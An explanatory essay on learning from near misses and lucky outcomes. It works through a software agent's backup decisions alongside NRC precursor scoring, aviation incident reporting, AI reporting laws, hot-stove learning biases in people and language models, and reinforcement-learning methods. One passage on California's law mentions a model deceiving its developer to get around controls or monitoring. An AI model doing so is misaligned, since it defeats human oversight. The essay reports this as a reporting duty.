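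The database agent can quantify the objection. The near miss is evidence that changes to the database corrupt data more often than the agent thought, and that colleagues have copies more often than it thought. Suppose its earlier belief about copies carried the weight of ten cases, in one of which a colleague had a copy. Its estimate of the chance of a rescue rises from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, but its estimate of the hazard rate nearly doubles. The expected loss from skipping the next backup therefore rises from 54 minutes to 96. If the agent had already been certain that the hazard rate was 1 in 50, only its estimate of the chance of a rescue would change, and the expected loss would fall to 49 minutes. In that case the objection is correct, but the agent should still make the backup.

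With the hazard rate at 2 in 51, skipping the backup would save time only if colleagues had a usable copy more than about 92% of the time. One rescue cannot establish that, but finding out where the colleague's copy came from might. If it came from a scheduled job that runs before every change, and the team has checked that it can restore the data from those copies, the agent already has a backup and does not need to make another.

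## Recording near misses and estimating how close they came

A record of near misses is more useful if it shows how near each one was. If a log records only that no data were lost, readers can't tell whether a tested, scheduled backup or luck saved the data.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) measures how close each worrying event at a nuclear plant came to disaster by estimating the probability that it would have ended in damage to the reactor core. It uses this method because meltdowns are too rare to learn about by counting them.

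### Scoring events at nuclear plants

In 1978 a review committee advised the NRC to make more use of operating experience when estimating risk. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, without damaging the core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) estimates that the Davis-Besse event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. The NRC set up the precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident, so it calculated this only in hindsight.

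The programme starts from the reports that plant operators must file after certain events. The Idaho National Laboratory reads them and keeps those that meet at least one criterion, such as a shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. This screening removes about 85% of reports. An analyst then reviews the rest and can dismiss some with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. The remaining events get a detailed analysis.

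For that, the analyst uses a risk model of the particular plant. The model contains event trees, each of which begins with something going wrong and branches at every safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree ends in either a safe state or core damage. The analyst changes the model to match the event, giving anything that failed a failure probability of 1. Safeguards that worked generally keep their ordinary failure probabilities, because they might have failed on another day. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in core damage gives the conditional core damage probability:

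$$\text{CCDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{initiating event, observed failures})$$

If the model treated successes as certain, as it does failures, every near miss would score zero because the core survived. The model therefore treats successes as uncertain, even though this may seem unfair to the plant.

Sometimes a safeguard is broken for weeks before anyone notices, because it wasn't needed during that time. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period, counting at most a year. The equivalent for a database team would be discovering that its restore tool had been broken for a month in which no change went wrong.

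An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. For events that begin with a shutdown or a loss of power, the precursor threshold can be higher at some plants. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana and the reactor shut down. The event scored 6 in a million, but the threshold there was 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

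Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and screening removed 141 of them, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The programme identified ten precursors that year, two of them still preliminary. One of the ten came from an inspection and had no event report. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so a count that treated all 74 alike would be a poor measure of risk.

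Recording near misses can also help identify a weak component before it contributes to an accident. Emergency diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record, although the ten-year trend is not statistically significant.

The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026) in June 2026. The report to Congress, which is meant to include significant precursors, listed no event at a commercial nuclear plant for fiscal year 2025, which implies that there were no significant precursors that year. The most recent significant precursor dates from 2002, when inspections at Davis-Besse found cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel, along with other faults. Together these problems scored 6 in 1,000.

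### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a storm with winds above 100 miles per hour struck the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, causing one of the two events that dominate the recent record. The storm damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down. Two diesel generators supplied the safety systems for about 25 hours. During that time, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed it. The core was not damaged. The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) scores the event at 8 in 10,000.

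| What happened | What the analysis assumed |
|---|---|
| The plant lost outside power | Certain |
| Debris clogged a strainer and operators bypassed it | Clogging certain; operators fail to bypass it 1 time in 1,000 |
| A fire pump that could have cooled the reactor was under maintenance | Out of service, but operators could restore it 9 times in 10 |
| Both generators ran throughout | Either could have failed, at its usual rate |
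| Power returned after about 25 hours | No chance within 12 hours; operators fail to restore it within 24 hours 2 times in 1,000 |

The most likely route to disaster was for both generators to fail, followed by both of the pumps that could have kept water in the reactor without the generators. That path contributes about 35% of the score, although none of the four machines failed that day.

The event scored highly even though inspectors found nothing worse than minor violations. The precursor programme scores events whether or not anyone was at fault, and a separate NRC process assesses failings in how the operator ran the plant. A company could likewise keep one record of how close each software agent's run came to disaster and another of how good the agent's decisions were.

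The score depends heavily on the model. The NRC estimates that uncertainty in the model's inputs alone could put the score anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The analysis also assumed that staff could have used portable pumps and generators, although staff never moved this equipment into place during the storm. Without that assumption, the score would have been almost ten times higher.

The NRC's *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021) describes how the estimate fell from an initial 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 10,000 after comments from the plant's owner and an industry group led the analysts to accept that operators could have restored power within 24 hours. The revision was small compared with the uncertainty, but it moved the event just below the threshold for a significant precursor. The rough size of such a score therefore matters more than which side of a threshold it falls on.

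### Counting corruptions instead of disasters

The same approach can help an agent learn from fewer runs. Suppose the team now copies its database so often that a stray copy rescues the data after nine corruptions in ten, instead of one in ten. An agent that makes 500 changes without a backup should then expect 10 corruptions, including one disaster that loses 3,000 minutes.

The agent could measure the danger by counting disasters, or by counting every corruption as 0.1 of a disaster, whether or not anyone had a copy.

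| Method | Expected total | Variance | Chance of a total of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each disaster as 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 37% |
| Count each corruption as 0.1 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.004% |

Variance measures how much the total would differ from one set of 500 changes to another. For disasters it is 500 × 0.002 × 0.998, or about 1. For the number of corruptions it is 500 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 9.8, and counting each one as 0.1 divides that by 100. The difference between the two methods is the luck of the rescues:

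$$\underbrace{0.998}_{\text{disasters}} = \underbrace{0.098}_{\text{how many corruptions}} + \underbrace{0.9}_{\text{which ones a copy rescues}}$$

About 90% of the variation in the number of disasters therefore comes from whether somebody happened to have a copy. An agent that counts only disasters has a 37% chance of seeing none in 500 changes and concluding that nothing is wrong. It would need about 5,000 changes to get an estimate as steady as it could get from 500 by counting corruptions.

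This works only if the 0.1 weight is about right. If copies actually rescue the data eight times in ten, the agent should expect two disasters, but its weighted count will still average one, however many runs it adds. Over 500 changes, the weighted count has a smaller average squared error than the plain count if the true share of corruptions ending in disaster is between about 4% and 26%. A rough weight is less useful when there is more data, because the plain count becomes steadier. Over 5,000 changes, the range narrows to between about 7.5% and 13.5%.

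The weight also determines whether the agent should make a backup at all. If one corruption in ten ends in disaster, skipping the backup loses 6 minutes on average (1/50 × 1/10 × 3,000), which is less than the 10 minutes a backup takes. Skipping is therefore the better choice with so many stray copies around. If more than one corruption in six ends in disaster, the agent should make the backup. Over 500 changes, the expected number of disasters is 1 at the first rate and 1.7 at the second, a difference too small to detect by counting disasters.

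The agent needs evidence from outside the same 500 runs to estimate the weight. If it sees ten corruptions and one disaster in those runs, estimates the weight as one tenth and multiplies by ten, it gets back the one disaster it had already counted and gains no precision. Other evidence is easy to collect in this case, because the agent can check on any ordinary day whether someone has a usable copy, without waiting for a corruption. If 200 such checks find no copy on 20 occasions, the true share without a copy is probably between 7% and 15%, low enough to justify skipping.

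Those checks would mislead the agent if whatever corrupts the database also tends to ruin the copies, perhaps because they share a disk. The NRC's analysts faced a similar problem at Duane Arnold, where debris that clogs one generator's strainer may also clog the other's. They used figures for environmental causes, under which about 13% of clogging events affect both strainers. Treating the strainers as independent would have made the loss of both generators look less likely than it was.

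### Imagining how an event could have been worse

A risk model includes only the failures that its builders thought of. Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, suggests a way to find others. A downward counterfactual is an imagined worse outcome of a past event. The analyst starts with a real event, looks for a small change that would have increased the loss by, say, 10%, and then looks for another change that would have made that version even worse. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with people taking turns.

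People seldom imagine how an event could have gone worse unless prompted. After a disaster they more naturally imagine how it could have gone better, and Woo adds that outcome bias discourages them from looking beyond what happened.

*Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*, a follow-up from 2020, discusses the 1971 earthquake in San Fernando, California, which killed 64 people and damaged the top 30 feet of the Van Norman dam. The reservoir was about half full at the time, but exactly a year earlier it had been nearly full. The paper cites an estimate that if the earthquake had struck then, the dam might have failed and killed between 71,600 and 123,400 people. The example is persuasive because it changes only the date of the earthquake, and the water really had been that high.

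Longer chains of hypothetical changes are less convincing. Woo starts from the crash of EgyptAir flight 990 in October 1999, which Woo attributes to a pilot's deliberate actions. The plane fell into the Atlantic, but Woo imagines it hitting boats near the coast, or crashing into the New York borough of Queens. In the last step, the pilot turns back and flies into a Manhattan skyscraper, which is close to what happened on 11 September 2001. Each step seems modest, but Woo already knew about the attacks and that the chain had to end there. Before the attacks, an analyst could have started from the same crash and reached many disasters that never happened.

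Woo's search ends only when nobody can think of another plausible way to make things worse, so an inventive group could go on almost indefinitely. It also gives no probability for the final disaster. The 2020 framework partly addresses both problems. Before searching, analysts decide which changes to allow and when to stop, for instance when volcanic ash reaches the concentration that would ground aircraft. Under the strictest version, no change may make the whole scenario less probable. But *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* acknowledges that analysts cannot estimate the probability of many changes from data and must rely on expert opinion.

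For the rescued database, the team would keep the agent's action fixed and change the circumstances. What would have happened if the agent had made a backup is a separate question. In one version, the colleague made the copy a day earlier, so a day's entries are missing. In another, the copy was on the same disk and the fault ruined it too. In a third, nobody noticed the corruption for a week, and by then copies of the damaged data had replaced all the good ones. The team could stop once it reaches a version that loses the full 3,000 minutes. It could then find out where people keep their copies and how quickly they notice damage, and use the answers to estimate a probability as the NRC does.

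### Reporting without blame

These methods work only if someone reports the near miss. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

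The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, in the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA's rules forbid it from punishing pilots on the basis of the reports, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean recent record.

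This protection matters because a near miss often leaves no damage for anyone else to find. A pilot who says nothing will probably face no consequences, so even a small risk of punishment is a reason to keep quiet. Denmark's experience suggests that this reason can be strong. After it passed a law in 2001 protecting aviation staff who report their own mistakes, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying had not become 60 times more dangerous, so the increase also shows why voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often near misses happen. A rise may only mean that people trust the scheme more.

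A software agent's log can show that it skipped a backup, even if nobody admits it. But the log may not show that the copy which saved the data existed only by chance. A company that penalises an engineer or agent for mentioning this gives them a reason to leave it out. The company can protect the report without excusing the decision. The FAA's waiver covers honest mistakes, so an agent that knew the risk and skipped the backup anyway would not qualify for an equivalent one.

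### Near misses in AI law

Two AI laws with incident-reporting duties in force in 2026 mostly require reports only after harm has happened. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Article 3's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. It covers only events that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

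The European Commission's 2021 draft also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but the final Act dropped those words. A separate duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems, but Article 73 uses the same definition, so it will exclude near misses whenever it takes effect. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions near misses, but only as supporting data in a report about a serious incident.

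California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers one kind of near miss. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition requires actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. But a developer must also report a model's deceiving it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

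Some laws not specific to AI go further. The EU's medical device rules kept the wording that the AI Act dropped, so a manufacturer may have to report that a diagnostic AI nearly caused a death. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily. The public AI Incident Database also accepts cases of "near harm", but it relies largely on news reports, which rarely cover such cases.

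If an agent corrupts a company's database and the company restores it from a stray copy, neither AI law requires the company to tell anyone. Other companies using the same agent would learn of the danger only if the first company chose to share its records.

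## Learning only from the actions one keeps taking

Even an agent that records every near miss in its own runs has no record of what would have happened if it had taken the actions it avoided. If it gives up an action after a bad start, it stops collecting the results that could have corrected its first impression. If an action starts well, the agent keeps taking it and eventually finds out whether the good start was luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

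*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives an everyday example. Someone goes to a good weekly lecture series for the first time and happens to hear a boring talk. They don't go back, so they go on believing that the series is boring. By contrast, someone who hears the one outstanding talk in a boring series will return the next week and soon learn that the series is boring.

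### An exact case

Suppose a risky option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, and a safe one always pays 0. The risky option is better because it pays +1 on average. A learner starts with the risky option and gives it up for good as soon as its average payoff so far falls below 0.

The average is below 0 exactly when the running total is. The total starts at 0 and can fall only one point at a time, so the learner quits when it first reaches −1. Let $q$ be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its current level. Half the time, this happens on the next try. Otherwise the total rises by 3 and then has to fall by four points, each with probability $q$:

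$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q^4$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.544$, so about 54% of learners abandon the better option. The equation also holds for $q = 1$, but $q$ must be less than 1 because a total that rises on average has some chance of never falling below its starting point. Most of the learners who abandon the option do so very early: 50% of all learners abandon it after one try, and another 3% after five.

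The learners who quit end with an average between −1 and 0. The other 46% keep trying the option, and their averages settle at the true value of +1. Across all learners, the final estimate averages about −0.05. The errors don't cancel out, because no learner keeps overestimating the option.

A learner who always tries the option ten times before applying the same rule abandons it only about 8% of the time. But if the option were bad, and yielded +1 or −3 with equal chance, the patient learner would lose 10 points on average in the first ten tries, while the hasty one would lose at most 3 before quitting. Denrell and March describe a general trade-off in which learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely, or who remember less reliably, are more willing to try risky and new things but also more likely to persist with poor ones.

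### Trying an option less often

Many learners cut back on an option after bad results without giving it up completely. A company that has had bad luck with graduates of one university may hire fewer of them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that cutting back is enough to produce the bias. In one example, payoffs vary around a true mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs average above 0, but only once more if they don't. The learner's average observed payoff is −0.141 in expectation, and negative for 58.7% of learners.

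The bias arises because later tries dilute good luck more than bad luck. If the first two payoffs average +1, they are 2 of 12 observations, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, they are 2 of 3, and the expected final average is −2/3. Denrell proves that the bias occurs with any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better start always leads to more tries. It also affects learners who give recent payoffs more weight. The bias fades as the number of tries grows, so it matters most for actions an agent takes rarely.

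Bayesian learners take the size of their sample into account, so their estimates are right on average. But when Denrell simulated Bayesian learners whose options had true values centred on 0, 53.4% of them ended up with an estimate below 0, even though only half of the options were below 0. The share rose to 57.7% when the payoffs were noisier. The pessimists tend to hold mild views based on little evidence, while the optimists hold stronger views based on more. Although none of them has made a mistake, someone who counted their opinions would conclude that most of the options were bad. Someone who averaged their estimates would not.

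A learner can also look cautious without disliking risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same expected value and symmetric payoffs, even when it follows an optimal learning policy. Trying an option that looks worse sacrifices expected reward, so even the best policy eventually stops trying it. An engineer who sees an agent avoiding a tool therefore can't tell from its behaviour alone whether training made it cautious or it was unlucky early on.

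### Exploration and irreversible harm

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes trying an option that looks worse in order to learn more about it. One common rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each option a score and chooses the highest:

$$\bar{x}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average payoff of option $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, $t$ is the number of rounds so far, and $c$ sets how much the learner explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks when the learner tries the option and slowly grows when it doesn't, so a learner who drew −1 on the first try would eventually return to the risky option.

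The same property makes the rule unacceptable when a failure is irreversible, because the learner will also keep returning to a disastrous option. Suppose an agent normally makes a backup but, to explore, skips it at random in 1 change out of 20. If someone can rebuild lost data in 3,000 minutes, skipping raises the expected time per change from 10 minutes to 12.5, which the information gained might justify. But over 1,000 changes, the agent has about a 63% chance of losing data at least once, and if nobody can rebuild the data, what the agent learns can't undo the loss.

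In this case the agent doesn't need to take the risk, since it can learn the hazard rate while making a backup every time. But it has to check for corruption, because its return is −10 whether or not the backup was needed.

Rich and Gureckis tested how much it helps to learn about avoided options. They had 101 people play a beekeeper visiting hives with 16 kinds of bee. Harvesting honey earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they were dangerous. A quarter of the kinds were dangerous, and recognising them required looking at two features together. Only one group found out what was in the hives they avoided. In a later test, that group made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the other group. People in the other group more often relied on a single feature, so they kept avoiding some of the friendly bees.

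In a computer simulation of the same kind of task, the bias disappeared when the learner received the same small amount of feedback but about randomly chosen options, so the problem was which results the learner saw rather than how few. An engineer could apply this by having the agent try a random sample of its changes on disposable copies of the database, although the results are only reliable to the extent that the copies resemble the real system.

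It is less certain how often people fall into the simplest version of the trap. Rich and Gureckis note that the effect with a single risky option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. One reason may be that people explore on purpose. In the beekeeping game, people who received no feedback about the hives they avoided harvested more at the start.

### Rare losses

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and keep taking a risk it should avoid. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev explains that people who read a description of a risk are at first oversensitive to rare outcomes, but once they learn from feedback, most behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me".

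An experiment by Barron and Erev in 2003 closely resembles the backup decision. People chose repeatedly between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss, but people took it 60% of the time. Buyers of new cars in Israel showed similar complacency in the late 1990s. Most chose more expensive radios with a detachable panel to deter thieves, but within two weeks most of them had stopped detaching it.

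One explanation is that people rely on small samples of their experience. If an agent based each decision on ten past changes picked at random, there would be about an 82% chance that none had corrupted the data, so it would usually skip the backup, however long its full record was. But Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) report conflicting evidence in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*. Studies of overall choice rates favour this explanation, while studies of individual decisions suggest that a sizeable minority of people are strongly short-sighted.

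### Which error to expect

Many learners give up an option that is good on average when its losses are small and frequent, because they meet a loss in their first few tries. If an option's losses are large and rare, most learners start well and keep choosing it even if it is bad on average. Denrell's 2007 theory allows for both errors, since it shows that learners can become risk-seeking when a gamble's payoffs include rare large losses.

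The two tendencies can also affect the same choice. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto make 400 choices in each of several problems, seeing only the payoff of the button they pressed. In one problem, they could have 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, which is worth 3.2 on average. Neglecting the less common zero would favour the gamble, while the hot stove effect would favour the sure 3 points. The students chose the gamble 48% of the time, compared with 63% in the earlier experiment that Fujikawa was repeating. Three students tried it only once in 400 rounds. The hot stove effect would produce this pattern if that one try paid zero, but students who simply liked sure payoffs might do the same.

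In another problem, the gamble was a 10% chance of 32 points, again worth 3.2 on average. Both tendencies favour the sure 3 points in this case, and students chose the gamble only 22% of the time. Making a backup is like this gamble, because it usually looks like a waste and only rarely brings a large benefit. Both tendencies therefore push a learner towards dropping precautions if it judges them by their results.

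Suppose an agent starts by skipping backups and stops for good once skipping has lost it more time than it has saved. It will nearly always stop at the first corruption, which comes after 50 changes on average. By then it has lost about 2,500 minutes overall. The agent learns the right habit through the hot stove effect, but only after the disaster. On a safer system, where 1 change in 1,000 corrupts the data, skipping is the better choice because it loses only 3 minutes per change on average. Yet more than a quarter of agents following the same rule would stop skipping there, because they would meet a corruption in their first 299 changes.

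### Language models that learn from outcomes

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared 110 people with two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each person or model chose between the same two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after every choice, so the hot stove effect could not arise. Each model received its history either as a running conversation or as a full summary in every prompt, making four setups.

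| Option A | Option B | Better on average | Models choosing B, range over setups | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 74–90% | 71% |
| 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | B | 14–49% | 28% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | B | 59–96% | 91% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | B | 50–61% | 65% |

In the first two tasks, both people and models mostly chose the worse option, as if they gave the rare event too little weight. This mistake lowered scores by only 0.1 points per round on average. The models made it for a different reason than people did. After the gamble lost 10, they mostly avoided it for one round and then returned to it. On average, their choices matched whichever option had just earned more in 78% to 91% of rounds, depending on the setup, compared with 67% for people. GPT-4o mini in a running conversation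 followed another rule even more closely, keeping an option that had just earned something and otherwise switching. Both rules ignore everything before the last round. The models mostly failed to use older results even when every prompt listed them all.

People also reacted to surprise in a way that the models didn't. In the first task, those who had just avoided the gamble chose it next 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, but only 48% of the time after seeing it win. Those who had just taken it were also more likely to switch after the rare loss. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people are looking for patterns in the sequence. This sequence had none, but looking for them could be useful in a system whose failures come in clusters.

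An agent that looked only at its last database change would make a backup only when that change had corrupted the database. It would lose 59 minutes per change on average, hardly better than the 60 it would lose by never making a backup.

Newer models can do much better when they only have to read a record. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between two gambles, showing either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff in both cases. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 did so much less often, especially when they saw past outcomes instead of odds. So extreme recency isn't built into all language models. But each choice was a single decision based on a finished list. About two in three lists of 20 database changes would include no corruption,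 and a model that averaged such a list perfectly would still miss the risk.

Models also differ in which losses they tolerate. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a card game with two good decks and two bad ones, and all five outscored people. The two good decks were equally valuable, but one had rarer penalties and the other had smaller, more frequent ones. By the end, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the deck with smaller, more frequent ones. People used both about equally.

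Models do worse when their own choices determine what they learn. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model passed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, without knowing that one succeeded 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 runs of 50 questions each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and a smaller model tended to settle on one helper within a few questions and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. The UCB rule mostly found the better helper. The hot stove effect could explain why the models settled so early, but so could persistence, since they kept to their choice whether or not it was right. In the paper's larger experiments, asking models to balance exploration against using what they knew often worked worse than choosing helpers at random.

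Training on such tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on repeated choices came closer than the untrained model to the total reward from always choosing the best option. But over 300 rounds, they were also more likely to stop choosing the best option and never return to it.

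## Training that rewards lucky results

Even an agent that keeps trying every action can learn the wrong lesson from luck, depending on how its training uses results to update the policy. With some methods, lucky and unlucky runs cancel out once there are enough of them, but with others the agent keeps favouring lucky results however much data it collects.

### An update that is right on average

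REINFORCE belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. With a baseline $b$, its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \big(G - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The baseline $b(s_t)$ is usually the policy's average return from situation $s_t$. The difference $G - b(s_t)$ is then a noisy estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is, on average, than what the policy usually does there.

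Suppose the policy makes a backup half the time. Its average return is −35, halfway between −10 and −60.

| What happens | Share of runs | Return | Return minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent backs up | 50% | −10 | +25 |
| It skips the backup and the data survive | 49% | 0 | +35 |
| It skips the backup and loses the data | 1% | −3,000 | −2,965 |

A run that skips the backup and does no harm gets more credit than a run that makes one. But skipping does harm in 1 run in 50, so the average credit for skipping is 49/50 × 35 − 1/50 × 2,965, or −25, and on average the update favours backups.

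Any other baseline would give the same average update, provided it doesn't depend on the action. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a short proof. The baseline's contribution to the average update is proportional to

$$b \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

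The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so changing the weights cannot change their sum. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the condition for language models: the baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the answer. (A baseline that uses information from later in the run can break this condition unless engineers construct it carefully.)

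A suitable baseline can make the updates much less noisy, as Santana explains, but it barely helps in the backup example. The best fixed baseline for this policy, −35, lowers the variance of the update by only about 1.4% compared with having none. Nearly all the variance comes from the rare loss of 3,000 minutes, and a fixed baseline is the same whether or not that loss occurs.

Subtracting the average return, the usual baseline, can even make updates noisier. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two actions, where one always gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. The baseline adds noise once the policy chooses the better action more than two thirds of the time. At 90%, the variance of the updates is 64 times as large as it would be without the baseline.

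The agent therefore has to average over many runs. Suppose it does 60 runs between updates and skips the backup in 30 of them. There is a 55% chance that none of the 30 loses data (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55), in which case skipping looks 10 minutes better than backing up and the update wrongly makes skipping more likely. In the other 45% of batches, the update pushes the policy much harder towards backing up, because even a single loss makes skipping look 90 minutes worse. With 300 skipped backups in each batch, only about 0.2% of batches would have no data loss.

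Reducing these swings can introduce bias. For example, capping every loss at 100 minutes would stop one disaster from dominating a batch, but it would also make the penalty for lost data too small, so the agent would learn to skip no matter how many runs it did.

### Imitating runs that turned out well

Another way to learn from past runs is to imitate the ones with high returns. A well-known example is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021 and described by Rawat (2026) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Engineers train a model on recorded runs to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. They then specify a high return, and the model produces the actions that tended to come before such a return.

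Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that training a model to produce a requested return can fail when chance affects the results, even with unlimited data. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The recorded runs contain these two actions and a third, also a gamble, equally often. Among the runs that received exactly 1, two thirds used the first action and one third used the second. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages −0.17. The second action's losses don't influence the model's choice, because the runs that lost did not receive 1.

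The backup example is worse, because asking for a lower return produces a better policy. The best possible return is 0, and only runs that skipped the backup achieved it, so a model asked for 0 will always skip and lose 60 minutes on average. If the model is asked for −10 instead, it will always make a backup, because nothing else gives exactly that return.

Paster and colleagues prove that the model can reliably reach a target only if selecting the runs that reached it doesn't change how the environment appears to behave. Database changes never corrupt anything in the runs with a return of 0, but they corrupt the data at the usual rate of 1 in 50 in the runs with a return of −10.

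Their repair, called ESPER, replaces each run's own return with the average return of similar runs:

1. One neural network sorts the runs into clusters, while a second network tries to use the cluster to predict what the environment will do next. Training pushes the first network towards clusters that reveal what the agent did but don't help the second network, which keeps luck out of the sorting.
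2. ESPER averages the returns in each cluster.
3. It trains a policy to predict actions from the situation and the cluster's average, so that engineers can ask for a high average instead of a high single return.

Ideally, ESPER would put the runs with a backup in one cluster, with an average of −10, and the runs without one in another, with an average of −60. Asking for the better average would then produce backups.

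On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1, while the Decision Transformer averaged about 0. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where chance decides which tiles appear, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer 57%. Training the Decision Transformer on 20 times as much data did not improve its play. However, ESPER needs a second network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. It also removes only the bias, so if the records contain 30 skipped backups and no disaster, the average for skipping is 0 and ESPER will recommend skipping.

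Developers often have a language model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that succeed and train the model on those. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating the successful attempts never lowers the success rate, even when luck affects the results, as long as "success" means what the developer wants. One small step of this training is equivalent to a REINFORCE update with a pass-or-fail reward.

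Learning from outcomes can be extremely slow. Under a pass-or-fail score, making a backup raises the success rate only from 98% to 100%. If the agent starts by making a backup half the time and then copies its successful runs, it will make one 50.5% of the time after one round. It would need about 230 rounds to get down to skipping the backup in 1 run in 100.

The gambling problem recurs when developers define success as a return above some threshold. Russo simulated 99 volatile options with an average return of 0.5 and one steady option with a return of 0.9. Moderately high thresholds sped up learning, because the steady option passed them reliably. Very high thresholds favoured volatile options that occasionally gave large returns. In the backup example, any threshold between −10 and 0 selects only the lucky runs that skipped the backup.

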